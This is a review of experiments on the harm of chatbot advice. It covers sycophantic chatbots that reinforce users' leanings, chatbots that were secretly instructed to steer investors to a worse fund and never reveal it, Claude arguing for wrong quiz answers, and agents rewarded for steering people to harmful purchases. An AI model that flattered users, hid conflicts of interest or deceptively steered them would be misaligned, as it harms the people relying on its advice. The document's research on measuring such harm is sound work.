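Some stakes aren't financial, such as a voter's loyalty to her party or a participant's wish to agree with a friendly chatbot. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, offers a way to detect misreporting of both kinds. The researcher needs an action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign. He first asks for the candidate's chance of winning, using a binarized scoring rule, and then offers a choice between two coin tosses:

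| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | The participant gets a prize and the campaign gets a donation | Neither |
| Apart | The participant gets the prize | The campaign gets the donation |

A participant who values the prize more if the candidate wins has a reason to overstate the candidate's chance. She also prefers "together", because the donation then makes a win more likely when she has the prize. By the same logic, a participant who chooses "apart" has understated the chance. A participant who reported truthfully is indifferent between the two options.

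The test shows the direction of the error but not its size. A single choice forces everyone to pick a side, so even a truthful participant will seem to have misreported unless she can say that she has no preference. The test also works only if the researcher can influence the event, which he can't do with a stock-market index. In most studies of financial advice, it is easier to ask about urns or unnamed companies, in which nobody has a stake.

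### A procedure for ordering and paying the questions

1. Before the chat, ask participants about any investments, jobs or loyalties that give them a stake in the event. Record which way they are leaning without paying for it, and do this in every group, because a first answer can anchor later ones.
2. Explain that there will be several tasks and that a computer will pay for one of them at random. Check that every belief question is safe before promising that it pays to treat each task separately.
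3. After the chat, ask for the decision first and the belief on a later screen, without letting participants go back. Blanco and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether stating beliefs first changes decisions, so the decision should come first when it is the main measure of harm.
4. Ask about the event itself, and pay for the answer in chances of winning a prize.
5. In each group, give a random subset only the decision, with the same chance of being paid for it. If they decide differently from the others, the belief question has affected the main result.
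6. Draw the question that counts after the last answer. Before announcing the result, ask participants how they chose their answers, because some may describe a hedge that their choices don't reveal.

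## Measuring the harm of sycophantic advice

Averaging over all users can hide the harm of sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot encourages each user to do what they already favour. Suppose 200 people can each put $10 into the venture, which loses an investor $2.50 on average. Half lean towards investing and half towards keeping the money. Without a chatbot, 70 of the 100 who lean towards investing do so, as do 30 of the other 100. A chatbot that praises everyone's instinct changes these figures to 85 and 15. There are 100 investors either way, so the average harm is zero. But the people who leaned towards investing lose 37.5 cents more on average, and the others lose 37.5 cents less.

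A researcher can see this only if she records each person's leaning before the chat, because the chat may change the answer they give afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann used this design for 30 different decisions, most of them paid.

### An experiment with thirty decisions

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten tasks, which a computer drew at random from the 30. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study of economic decisions, so they could not pick ones that seemed likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, splitting savings between a bank account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill and deciding how many dull counting jobs to take on. Twenty-four of the 30 tasks were paid. At the end, the computer picked one of each participant's ten tasks and carried out the decision.

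After reading a task and answering two questions about it, participants clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to a baseline chatbot, or talked to a more sycophantic one. Everyone did at least three tasks under each condition, so the researchers could compare each person's decisions across conditions.

The baseline instructions asked for a friendly conversation with replies of about two sentences. The more sycophantic version added a request to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". About half the chats used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2. The researchers supplied an opening message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, and 86% of participants sent it unedited. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes.

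To check that the chatbots were sycophantic, the researchers had another AI model read every conversation and list the considerations the chatbot raised. The participant's leaning was supported by 62% of the baseline chatbot's considerations and 77% of the more sycophantic version's.

The leaning question needs care, as a mistake in a task about carbon offsets shows. Participants stated the smallest payment they would accept instead of having an offset bought. A high figure meant that a participant valued the offset highly, but the button labels implied the reverse. Most participants seem to have followed the labels, and the researchers found only three of 347 conversations where anyone noticed the contradiction. Dropping the task barely changed the main result, but the same mistake in a single-task study could have made the leanings uninterpretable.

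### Measuring polarization

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the difference in average choices between people who initially leaned one way and those who initially leaned the other. Suppose participants can send a stranger up to $3. Without a chat, those leaning towards a substantial gift send $1.80 on average and those leaning towards little or nothing send $0.80, so polarization is $1.00. If the averages after a chat are $1.70 and $0.90, polarization has fallen to $0.80.

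The researchers estimate this change with the regression

Choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·Chat·Up + β₂·Chat·Down + error.

Up equals 1 for people leaning towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, Down is the reverse, and Chat equals 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. In the example, α is $0.80, the average gift of people who lean down and don't chat. β₀ is $1.00, the gap between people leaning up and people leaning down when neither group chats. β₁ is −$0.10, the effect of the chat on people leaning up, and β₂ is +$0.10, its effect on people leaning down. The change in polarization is β₁ − β₂, or −$0.20. To combine tasks measured in dollars, percentages and hours, the researchers divide the choices in each task by the standard deviation of those choices among people who didn't chat.

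The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the differences from no chat.

| Effect compared with no chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Polarization of choices | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Polarization of confidence | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.00) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
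| Size of errors on objective tasks | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) |
| Certainty on subjective tasks | +0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | +0.20 (0.16 to 0.24) |

Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot mostly argued for what people already favoured, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged.

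Few of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed through professional mailing lists expected this result. Of those surveyed, 85% correctly predicted that the baseline chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. But the 110 who went on to make predictions for individual tasks expected an average increase of only 0.08 standard deviations.

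The headline figures may exaggerate the fall in polarization because, as the appendix notes, three of the tasks offered only a yes-or-no choice. If nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating would cooperate anyway, a chat can hardly make them more cooperative, but it can easily make them less so. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' stated certainty, the baseline effect shrank from 0.22 to 0.14.

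The second concerns the more sycophantic chatbot, whose effect differed between the two models. With GPT-4o, it still reduced polarization, by 0.12 standard deviations. With GPT-5.2, it increased polarization by an estimated 0.05, with a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.14. The extra instruction therefore shifted the effect by about 0.3 standard deviations in the newer model and by only 0.05 in the older one. The experiment doesn't show that a newer model told to flatter would polarize people, but it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the experts predicted.

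### Polarization and harm

A chat can reduce polarization while making people's estimates less accurate. In one task, participants estimated the probability that a marble had come from a red bag, and the correct answer was 43%. Suppose that without a chat, people leaning towards the blue bag say 43% and people leaning towards the red bag say 60%. After a chat, they say 50% and 58%. The gap falls from 17 points to 8, but the average error rises from 8.5 points to 11. The task paid $3 for an answer within five points of the truth, so the people who began with the right answer would also lose their bonus.

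In other tasks, nobody can say which choice was right. In one published transcript, a participant was playing a game in which three people each had $3 to keep or put into a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.2 and split it equally, so each contributor got back 40 cents for every dollar they put in. The participant was leaning towards giving little. The baseline chatbot explained the arithmetic correctly but also suggested contributing 40–50%, and he gave $1.61. Compared with giving nothing, this cost him 97 cents and earned each of the other two 64 cents. A participant like him reduces measured polarization whether or not he is glad he gave the money.

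The direct evidence on harm therefore comes from the seven tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann class as objective, such as the tax estimate, all of which were paid. The baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on average. The more sycophantic one reduced them by 0.10 in the simplest analysis, but by only 0.04 in the analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, where the true effect could easily be zero. The extra sycophancy therefore reduced the benefit by an estimated 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, depending on the analysis, and neither estimate is precise.

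The researchers measured the size of people's errors rather than the money those errors lost them. Most of these tasks paid a fixed $3 prize for coming close enough, so errors could shrink without anyone earning more. Counting the winners in each group would give the average harm in money. The researchers could extend this calculation to several tasks they class as subjective. In the voting task, for example, paying 30 cents to vote raised the chance of a $2 gain from 25% to 75%, so anyone who abstained gave up 70 cents on average.

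Advice can also mislead some people even when it produces an average gain, and researchers can use the recorded leanings to find them. On an objective task, each person leans either towards the right answer or away from it. A sycophantic chatbot should help the first group and hurt the second, so the change in error among the second group is the most informative figure. The published analysis of errors combines the two groups.

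### The explanation that people learned something

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot made people's choices more similar by telling them things they had overlooked. Someone leaning towards more counting jobs has probably already thought about the money, so a passing remark that the work is tedious may affect her more than three arguments in favour. More than a third of the points the baseline chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. The effect was also larger among people who had initially misunderstood the task (0.36 against 0.19), as one would expect if the chatbot was clearing up confusion. However, that difference could be due to chance.

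The results rule out several rival explanations. More flattery left choices further apart, but it should have drawn them closer together if flattery had backfired by making people suspicious. Chats with a larger share of supporting arguments reduced polarization less, so the content mattered, which it shouldn't have if people had simply benefited from more time to think. Random carelessness would also bring the two groups' averages together, but it wouldn't make answers more accurate.

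That last reply is strong for the objective tasks but weaker for the other 23, where nobody can measure accuracy. On those tasks, people became more certain that they had made the best choice for themselves, which the researchers treat as a sign of better decisions. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more (0.20 standard deviations against 0.13) while offering more one-sided arguments, so the increase in certainty is poor evidence that people learned.

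The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured, but it didn't move their choices in that direction. Self-reported confidence alone would have suggested that this chatbot polarized them. People who feel more confident may also be slower to change their minds later, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Paid and unpaid tasks

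The six unpaid tasks were about leasing a hybrid car, government spending on a disease, support for a bill that would cause inflation, a price for two bags of coffee, the future of the stock market and the present value of $100 due in six months. The coffee question was the only one of the 30 tasks in which the baseline chatbot polarized answers by a marginally significant amount (p = 0.054). With 30 tasks, one or two such results should be expected by chance, so this one is little evidence that the chatbot polarizes answers about coffee or answers to unpaid questions in general.

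Conlon and Schwardmann don't report the effect separately for paid and unpaid tasks, but their other figures make it almost certain that the baseline chatbot reduced polarization in the paid tasks too, by an unknown amount. The point estimates show a reduction in 25 of the 30 tasks. Coffee, an unpaid task, was one of the five exceptions, so polarization fell in at least 20 of the 24 paid tasks. The unpaid tasks also make up only about a fifth of the decisions. For them to account for the whole average effect, the chatbot would have had to reduce polarization in those tasks by more than one standard deviation, which would have eliminated the entire gap between the two groups.

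To measure the effect of payment, the researchers would have to take one task, such as the tax estimate, and pay a random half of participants for it. Comparing the two sets of tasks wouldn't isolate that effect, because the tasks also differ in subject.

### How typical the conversations were

A three-minute chat about a task that someone else has set is unlike an evening spent discussing a plan to leave a job. The experiment also supplied the opening message, which described each task fairly neutrally, whereas a real user might leave out inconvenient facts or ask only for reasons to go ahead. 87% of chats ended before the time limit, which suggests that most people had said what they wanted to. But in an hour-long survey with ten tasks, people were unlikely to be discussing subjects that interested them enough to talk for hours.

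Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether their baseline chatbot was unusually restrained by sending the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counting the supporting and opposing considerations in the replies. All the models favoured the user's side, but 65% did so less than the baseline chatbot, and none matched the more sycophantic one. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

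Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this with a different method in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, kept the topics where a model's verdict was consistent, and then asked the model again while stating a preference opposite to its verdict. Models reversed their verdicts between 5% and 56% of the time. More capable models did so less often, which fits the absence of an upward trend. But the rates varied by subject, from 7% for the environment to 32% for relationships and work and 39% for education. An average across economic tasks could therefore understate sycophancy in the conversations where people most want reassurance.

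Both comparisons look only at a model's first reply. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly defend wrong answers to factual questions. GPT-5.4-mini ended up with 60% accuracy when given no special instructions, 82% when told to put accuracy first, and 9% when told to agree. Longer conversations give the user more chances to push, so results from short chats may not carry over to them.

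### Paying to learn whether people want flattery

If users want more flattery, competition could lead companies to provide it. Asking people whether they enjoyed a chat is a weak test of whether they want more, since their answers have no consequences for them. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants after each chat whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect.

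People asked for the same chatbot about 65% of the time, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so after talking to the more sycophantic one. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Using the newer model instead of GPT-4o had a clearer effect, raising demand by 5.6 points. These choices are incentive compatible, because asking for the less preferred chatbot could only make the next chat worse, but the incentive is just a small chance of a slightly better three-minute conversation.

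Participants also chose whether to use a conversation on the current task or save it for the last one. The total number of conversations was the same either way, so the choice shows where people most wanted advice, but not whether they wanted any. They asked for advice more often on complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less often on moral ones. They were no more likely to seek advice on tasks where it polarized them more.

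A study of personal problems seems to contradict the finding on demand. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they would most like to continue with. The two studies differ in both their subjects and the chatbots they compared. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already flattered people with one that flattered them more, so users may like moderate flattery but tire of more. Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in ratings from 398 people. Participants rated an accuracy-first version of the chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version, but they didn't rate either of two more sycophantic versions above the ordinary one.

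The price people would pay for a chatbot's advice would measure demand better than a choice between chats. A researcher could give participants $5, let them try two chatbots, and use a randomly drawn price to find out how much they would pay for one of the chatbots to advise them on a decision worth $20. If participants pay extra for the chatbot that lowers their earnings, the researcher could count the price as part of their loss or conclude that they value the chatbot's company. To find out which is right, she would have to show participants their losses and let them choose again.

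### Experiments that found harm

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how agreement could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose someone is trying to work out a rule from examples. An impartial source picks examples from the true rule, so her belief moves towards the truth. A sycophantic source picks examples that fit her guess. If she treats them as impartial evidence, she becomes surer of her guess with each one. Let p(h) be the probability she gives to rule h at the start, and let her pick her guess h* with the same probabilities. Averaged over her possible guesses and the examples d that follow,

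Σ p(h*) Σ p(d | h*) p(h | d) = p(h),

where the first sum runs over guesses and the second over examples. Across many such people, the chance of believing the true rule is no higher after the examples than before, although each person feels that she has learned something.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to solve a well-known puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that rise by two, and a sequence like 8-10-12 seems to confirm it. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were of it, and received another sequence.

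| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. This is good evidence that a poor choice of examples can stop people from finding the truth, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot left them worse off than no advice. People working alone on this puzzle also tend to test sequences that fit their guess. Everyone received $1.10 whatever they answered, so false confidence didn't reduce their pay. A study could instead offer a prize for the right rule and let people choose between betting on their answer and taking a known chance of the same prize. This would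 put a monetary value on both the missed discovery and the misplaced confidence.

The results probably differ from those of the 30-task experiment because users had different information. In the puzzle, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, so users had nothing else to learn from when the selection was biased. In the economic tasks, participants had a full description of the problem, and the chatbot raised some arguments against their leaning. Sycophancy is likely to do the most harm when users depend on the chatbot for evidence and cannot check it independently.

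A small study of programming had a similar result. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices used two chatbots to fix faulty machine-learning models. One chatbot endorsed users' misconceptions and the other corrected them. People performed significantly worse with the first, but 71% noticed no difference. Like the experiment by Cheng and colleagues on quarrels, this one had no group without a chatbot, so it measures how much worse people did with flattery than with good criticism.

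Naveed and Fain looked for a similar effect on writing. Their participants drafted two emails, received feedback from one version of the chatbot and revised them. The final quality didn't differ significantly between versions. But with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed differences smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and every average effect in the 30-task experiment was smaller than that.

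Sycophantic advice may be more dangerous when it concerns politics or self-image. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about four divisive political issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect, while models told to flatter or to challenge caused some shifts in attitudes. Batista and Griffiths report that the flattering conversations also led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. These ratings were unpaid, but a researcher could test inflated self-regard with money. She could have participants write a short business plan, let a chatbot comment on it, and then offer them a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $5 if judges rank the plan in the top half. Someone whose plan has a 20% chance of ranking that high loses $1 on average by taking the gamble.

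### Two trials with better controls

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, is designed to separate the effect of agreement from that of inaccuracy. The plan is for 800 Americans to answer multiple-choice questions and then see an AI's answer to 30 of them. When a participant is wrong, the AI agrees 45% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. It gives the correct answer at nearly the same rate in both groups (44% and 47%), because the less agreeable AI more often suggests a different wrong answer. If the group with the more agreeable AI ends up more overconfident, agreement itself is the likely cause.

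In the trial, researchers pay participants for correct answers and for accurate beliefs about whether the AI is right. They also give participants an incentive to rate each answer according to the kind of assistant they would like, and ask how much they would pay for an AI that fits those ratings. At the end, participants predict their score on ten further questions, and the researchers compare the prediction with their actual score. The registration contains no results.

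At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment on economic decisions that separates two kinds of sycophancy. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes numerical sycophancy as shifting an estimate towards the user's belief, and verbal sycophancy as adding praise to the same estimate. The researchers vary both and record how confident people were at the start. They have not announced results. The distinction matters for companies because praise is easy to remove without changing the facts a model gives. In the 30-task experiment, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did, but the experiment did not assign the two separately.

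### Testing for rare, severe and slow harm

Averages over thousands of short chats reveal little about cases where a chatbot persuades someone to make a ruinous decision. If the baseline chatbot had pushed 1% of its users two standard deviations further in the direction they were leaning, polarization would have risen by only 0.04. That is less than the experiment's margin of error of 0.07, and the chatbot's effect on everyone else would have hidden the increase.

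To find rare harm, a researcher should define a very bad decision in advance, such as staking everything on a losing bet, and count how many people in each group make it. If 1% of people make that decision without a chat and 1.5% make it after one, she needs about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She can use a smaller sample if she recruits people who seem most at risk, such as those who are very confident of a wrong answer before the chat, but the results then won't apply to users in general.

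It would be unethical to risk anyone's savings to study severe harm, but a researcher can reproduce its structure with a small budget. Participants could receive $10 and three chances to stake any part of what they have left on the venture, which has a 25% chance of success. Someone who stakes everything each time has a 98% chance of finishing with nothing. The researcher can use each participant's choices to calculate their chance of finishing with nothing, then compare it between groups.

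AI companies can randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot. If one group received a less flattering version, and users in both groups agreed to share financial records, researchers could compare the groups' large losses over months. The other group would have to keep the current version, so that nobody received more flattery than usual for the study.

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is a useful model for measuring slow harm because it included a group that used no AI. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and they had a weaker preference for getting advice from friends and family over AI than people with the neutral one. In a separate study, a single sycophantic chat left people feeling less need to discuss the problem with anyone else. If this continues for months, they may miss objections from friends that would have corrected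 a bad plan.

A paid version of the three-week study would add decisions in the first week, the last week and some months later. Participants should make some of these decisions without the chatbot, to show whether their own judgement has changed. Before other decisions, they could choose between advice from the chatbot and from a person with a better record, to show whether they give up money to hear from the chatbot. The chatbot should also remember earlier conversations, as many commercial ones do, whereas the one in the original study started afresh each time.

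## Measuring the harm of advice that serves someone else

A chatbot run by a bank or a shop pushes every user towards what its owner wants to sell, whereas a sycophantic chatbot pushes each user the way she already leans. The harm from the seller's chatbot is easier to measure, because a researcher can set its goal. She chooses options where she knows which is better for the participant, picks at random which one the chatbot promotes, and counts how many people follow its advice and choose the worse one.

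The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues is the clearest example so far. They ran it in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Of these, 2,300 were investors, and the others played financial advisers or banks.

### Two funds on one index

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods (400 units were worth £1). She first chose an amount x, from 15 to 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

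She then chose between two providers. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the fund's final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For almost any amount, one provider is better overall, although the choice looks like a trade-off because each is cheaper on one fee.

If β is the charge per purchase and α is the percentage fee, the fund pays out

(x − β)(1 − α) × S,

where S is what one unit invested in every period grows to by the end. S depends only on the index, and both funds track the same index. The better provider is therefore the one with the larger value of (x − β)(1 − α), whatever the index does.

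For an investor who puts in all 100 units, this net factor is 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 with B. If the index falls in all six periods, S is about 4.22, so A pays 376 units and B pays 385. If the index rises in all six, S is about 16.58, so A pays 1,479 units and B pays 1,512. B pays 2.2% more than A in all 64 possible histories of the index.

People who invest less should choose A, because B's higher purchase charge takes a larger share of a small investment. A is better when

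(x − 2) × 0.91 > (x − 6) × 0.97,

which simplifies to 4 > 0.06x, or x below about 66.7. Since x had to be a whole number, A was better up to 66 units and B from 67.

An investor could find the answer by expressing the purchase charge as a percentage of x and adding the other fee. At 100 units, A costs 2% + 9% = 11% and B costs 6% + 3% = 9%. At 50 units, A costs 13% and B costs 15%. This shortcut always works here because the two fees multiply to the same number for both providers.

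Investors committed to investing an amount, x, before they saw the exact fees or received any advice. Otherwise, a chatbot could have changed which fund was better for an investor by persuading her to invest a different amount.

### Why caution cannot excuse the worse fund

The participant who puts her $10 into the venture may simply enjoy a gamble, but a taste for gambling can't explain why someone would invest 100 units through A. A cautious investor wants more money if the index falls, a gambler wants more if it rises, and B gives more to both. Mistaken forecasts can't explain the choice either, because A would not be the better option even if a chatbot had convinced the investor that the index would crash. Greubel and colleagues add that B still ranks above A in many theories that reject the standard account of risk, including one in which people try to avoid regret.

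In some groups, another participant earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund, so she might have given up a few pence of her own payment as a favour. But one of the chatbots steered people just as strongly even though no other participant earned money from their choice, so generosity cannot explain its influence.

The formula also gives the loss in money, |4 − 0.06x| × S. For every unit of S, the wrong fund costs 2 units when x is 100 units, but only 0.04 when x is 66. The share of people who chose badly therefore doesn't measure how much they lost. Greubel and colleagues report shares, but anyone with their data could calculate each investor's loss exactly.

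### What the advice did to choices

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so after a conversation with an adviser.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Untrained person earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
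| Financial professional earning a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. Their instructions were to answer in at most three short sentences, subtly steer undecided investors towards one provider, and never reveal that they favoured it. Investors could send up to ten messages, but most often sent one. In a separate check without a fund to promote, the model identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 cases, so the bad advice came from its instructions rather than from poor arithmetic.

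If the neutral chatbot promoted each fund equally often, about 61% of its users would choose well, only three percentage points fewer than without advice. As with sycophancy, most of the harm would not show up in the average.

The comparison with the no-advice group has a weakness, because Greubel and colleagues ran the groups one after another on different days instead of randomly assigning who received advice. The no-advice group was about three years older on average than the neutral chatbot's users, and more of its members came from Africa. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little. The benefit of good advice went from 23.6 to 21.6 points and the damage from bad advice from 29.3 to 30.2. The gap between good and bad advice is more reliable, because a random draw decided which fund each chatbot promoted.

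Participants' ratings would have revealed very little of this harm. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could treat unusually low satisfaction as a warning sign. But an average of 3.75 would look respectable in most customer surveys, and a firm could tell it was low only by comparing it with the rating for good advice.

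### Who had something to lose

The 63.7% combines two groups with very different results. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, compared with only 28.1% of those who put in less. One likely reason is that people looked for the lower percentage fee, which is usually a sensible way to compare funds. Here that rule always leads to B, which is the better fund for large investments but not for small ones. So the larger investors' high score doesn't show that they had worked out the answer, although they also had somewhat higher financial literacy.

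People who would have chosen well had the most to lose from bad advice. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of large investors who chose well fell from 87.7% to 48.4%. The share fell less among small investors, from 28.1% to 15.8%, because most of them were already choosing the wrong fund.

Good advice had the opposite pattern, helping small investors more than large ones. The share of small investors who chose well rose to 74.4% with the neutral chatbot and 85.6% with the bank's. Among large investors, who had less room to improve, it rose to 95.0% and 93.3%.

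The measured harm therefore depends on the fees the researchers chose. With a threshold of 90 units instead of 67, the familiar rule would have misled more people in the no-advice group. That group would have done worse, so bad advice would have seemed less harmful. Studies should either use one pair of funds and report how people choose without advice on each side of the threshold, or use several pairs in which different rules of thumb lead to the right answer.

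### Telling people about the bank's interest

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that their choice would affect the bonus of another participant, who played the bank. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% resisted it, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −7 to +9 points, so knowing about the bonus might have protected a few people, but it did not protect most of them.

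The warning also left out how large the bonus was and which fund would trigger it. Telling investors that the bank earned £2.50 if they chose fund A would have been a stronger test, because it would have given them a specific recommendation to distrust.

### Comparing the chatbot with paid people

Human advisers steered investors in both directions, but less than the chatbots did. Untrained advisers moved fewer investors than the bank's chatbot did, by 9.9 percentage points for the better fund and 13.6 points for the worse one. The evidence on professionals is much weaker because only 200 investors met one. When the worse fund was promoted, the difference between professionals and the chatbots could easily be due to chance.

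Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the chatbots' greater success. Chatbots mentioned fees somewhat more often than people did (91% against 81% of conversations), but the types of argument did not account for their greater success. When GPT-5 mini rated each conversation for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, the chatbots averaged 6.2 and the people 4.7. Controlling for this rating reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, but explaining the chatbots' success by their persuasiveness is rather circular. GPT-5 mini had also given the chatbots' advice, though another company's model produced similar results when used as the rater.

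The gap may also exist because the chatbots were told never to recommend the other fund, while the human advisers had only a commission. A human adviser who realised that she was promoting the worse fund could give up the £2.50 and tell the truth. The comparison therefore combines how well people and chatbots persuade with how willing they are to mislead. To separate the two, a researcher could ask advisers afterwards which fund they thought was better, and pay them for the right answer.

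### From what steering can do to how often it happens

Because the chatbots had orders to promote a fund, the experiment shows what steering can do and not how often chatbots steer. The two questions need different evidence, which researchers can then combine. If a chatbot recommends the worse fund to a share s of its users and the better fund to the rest, and people respond as they did to the neutral chatbot, the percentage who choose well is

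87.2 − 52.8s.

This equals the no-advice figure of 63.7 when s is about 0.45. If a chatbot gave bad advice in 10% of conversations, 82% of its users would end up with the better fund, so people would do better on average with it than without it. The people it misled would still be worse off, and a bank with millions of customers would mislead many of them.

To estimate s, a researcher could tell a model what the bank earns from each fund, without telling it to promote either, and record its recommendations to thousands of simulated investors. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar study, in which commercial incentives led models to favour more expensive sponsored products or hide the conflict of interest. The combined estimate would assume that people find these recommendations as convincing as those a model was told to make. It would also assume that people don't learn from experience, which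 an experiment with a single choice cannot test.

### Quiz takers who met honest and deceptive persuaders

A quiz also provides a benchmark, because its questions have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 Americans answer ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, a random draw decided whether that person or model argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the input might not be helpful.

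People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who could win £10 for being among the most successful, had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. A second study found similar effects on accuracy with DeepSeek v3.

These figures measure harm in right answers. They can't be converted into money because quiz takers competed for a fixed number of £10 prizes rather than earning a set amount for each right answer. The prizes went to the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who met a persuader and the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. The average prize money per person was therefore about 71p with a persuader and £1.39 without one, however well or badly people answered. Deceptive advice could change who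 won a prize, but it could not reduce the total.

If the researchers had paid 50p for each right answer, they could have measured the effect of the advice in money. Deceptive advice from Claude would have cost people about 7.6p per question, and truthful advice would have earned them about 6.1p. A flat rate also gives everyone the same reason to try, whereas someone who has already missed several questions in a contest may give up.

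The comparison with people working alone is also flawed because they could move on after 20 seconds, while everyone with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If extra time improves answers, the comparison overstates the benefit of truthful advice and understates the harm of deceptive advice.

Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer. These ratings averaged 66.5% for people working alone and 78.9% for people who talked to Claude. Yet those who talked to Claude got slightly fewer answers right, about 69% averaged over honest and deceptive conversations. The ratings were unpaid, so testing whether people would have acted on their confidence would require a scoring rule.

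Because the quiz had ten questions, it also shows how Claude's influence changed over time, which a single choice between funds cannot show. People became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, by about 1.6 points per question, while its influence barely changed when it argued for the right one. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who caught Claude in an error began to discount its advice. Someone choosing a pension fund may not discover such an error for decades, so this discounting probably protects people less in the decisions where bad advice is most expensive.

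### Hypothetical purchases

The trial by Sabour and colleagues gave its AI agents a goal even more directly. The manipulative agent received 100 points for leading a participant to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. It also had the participant's scores on a personality test.

In the financial part of the trial, participants considered options for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. For each, one option suited a fictional user's needs and budget. The others were a product that didn't exist, one that cost too much, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it expensive later.

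Participants rated each option from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. Nobody bought anything, and everyone received about £8. The top 10% received about £2 more for the quality of their conversations and for finishing on time. Participants lost nothing by rating a fraudulent product highly, and some might have done so to be agreeable.

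The financial results are also hard to interpret. According to the abstract, 62.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative agent and 35.8% with the neutral one, but the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The difference is either about 27 or about 33 points. A move from one harmful option to another also counts as a harmful shift, even if the new option costs less, so the percentages cannot be used to calculate a loss.

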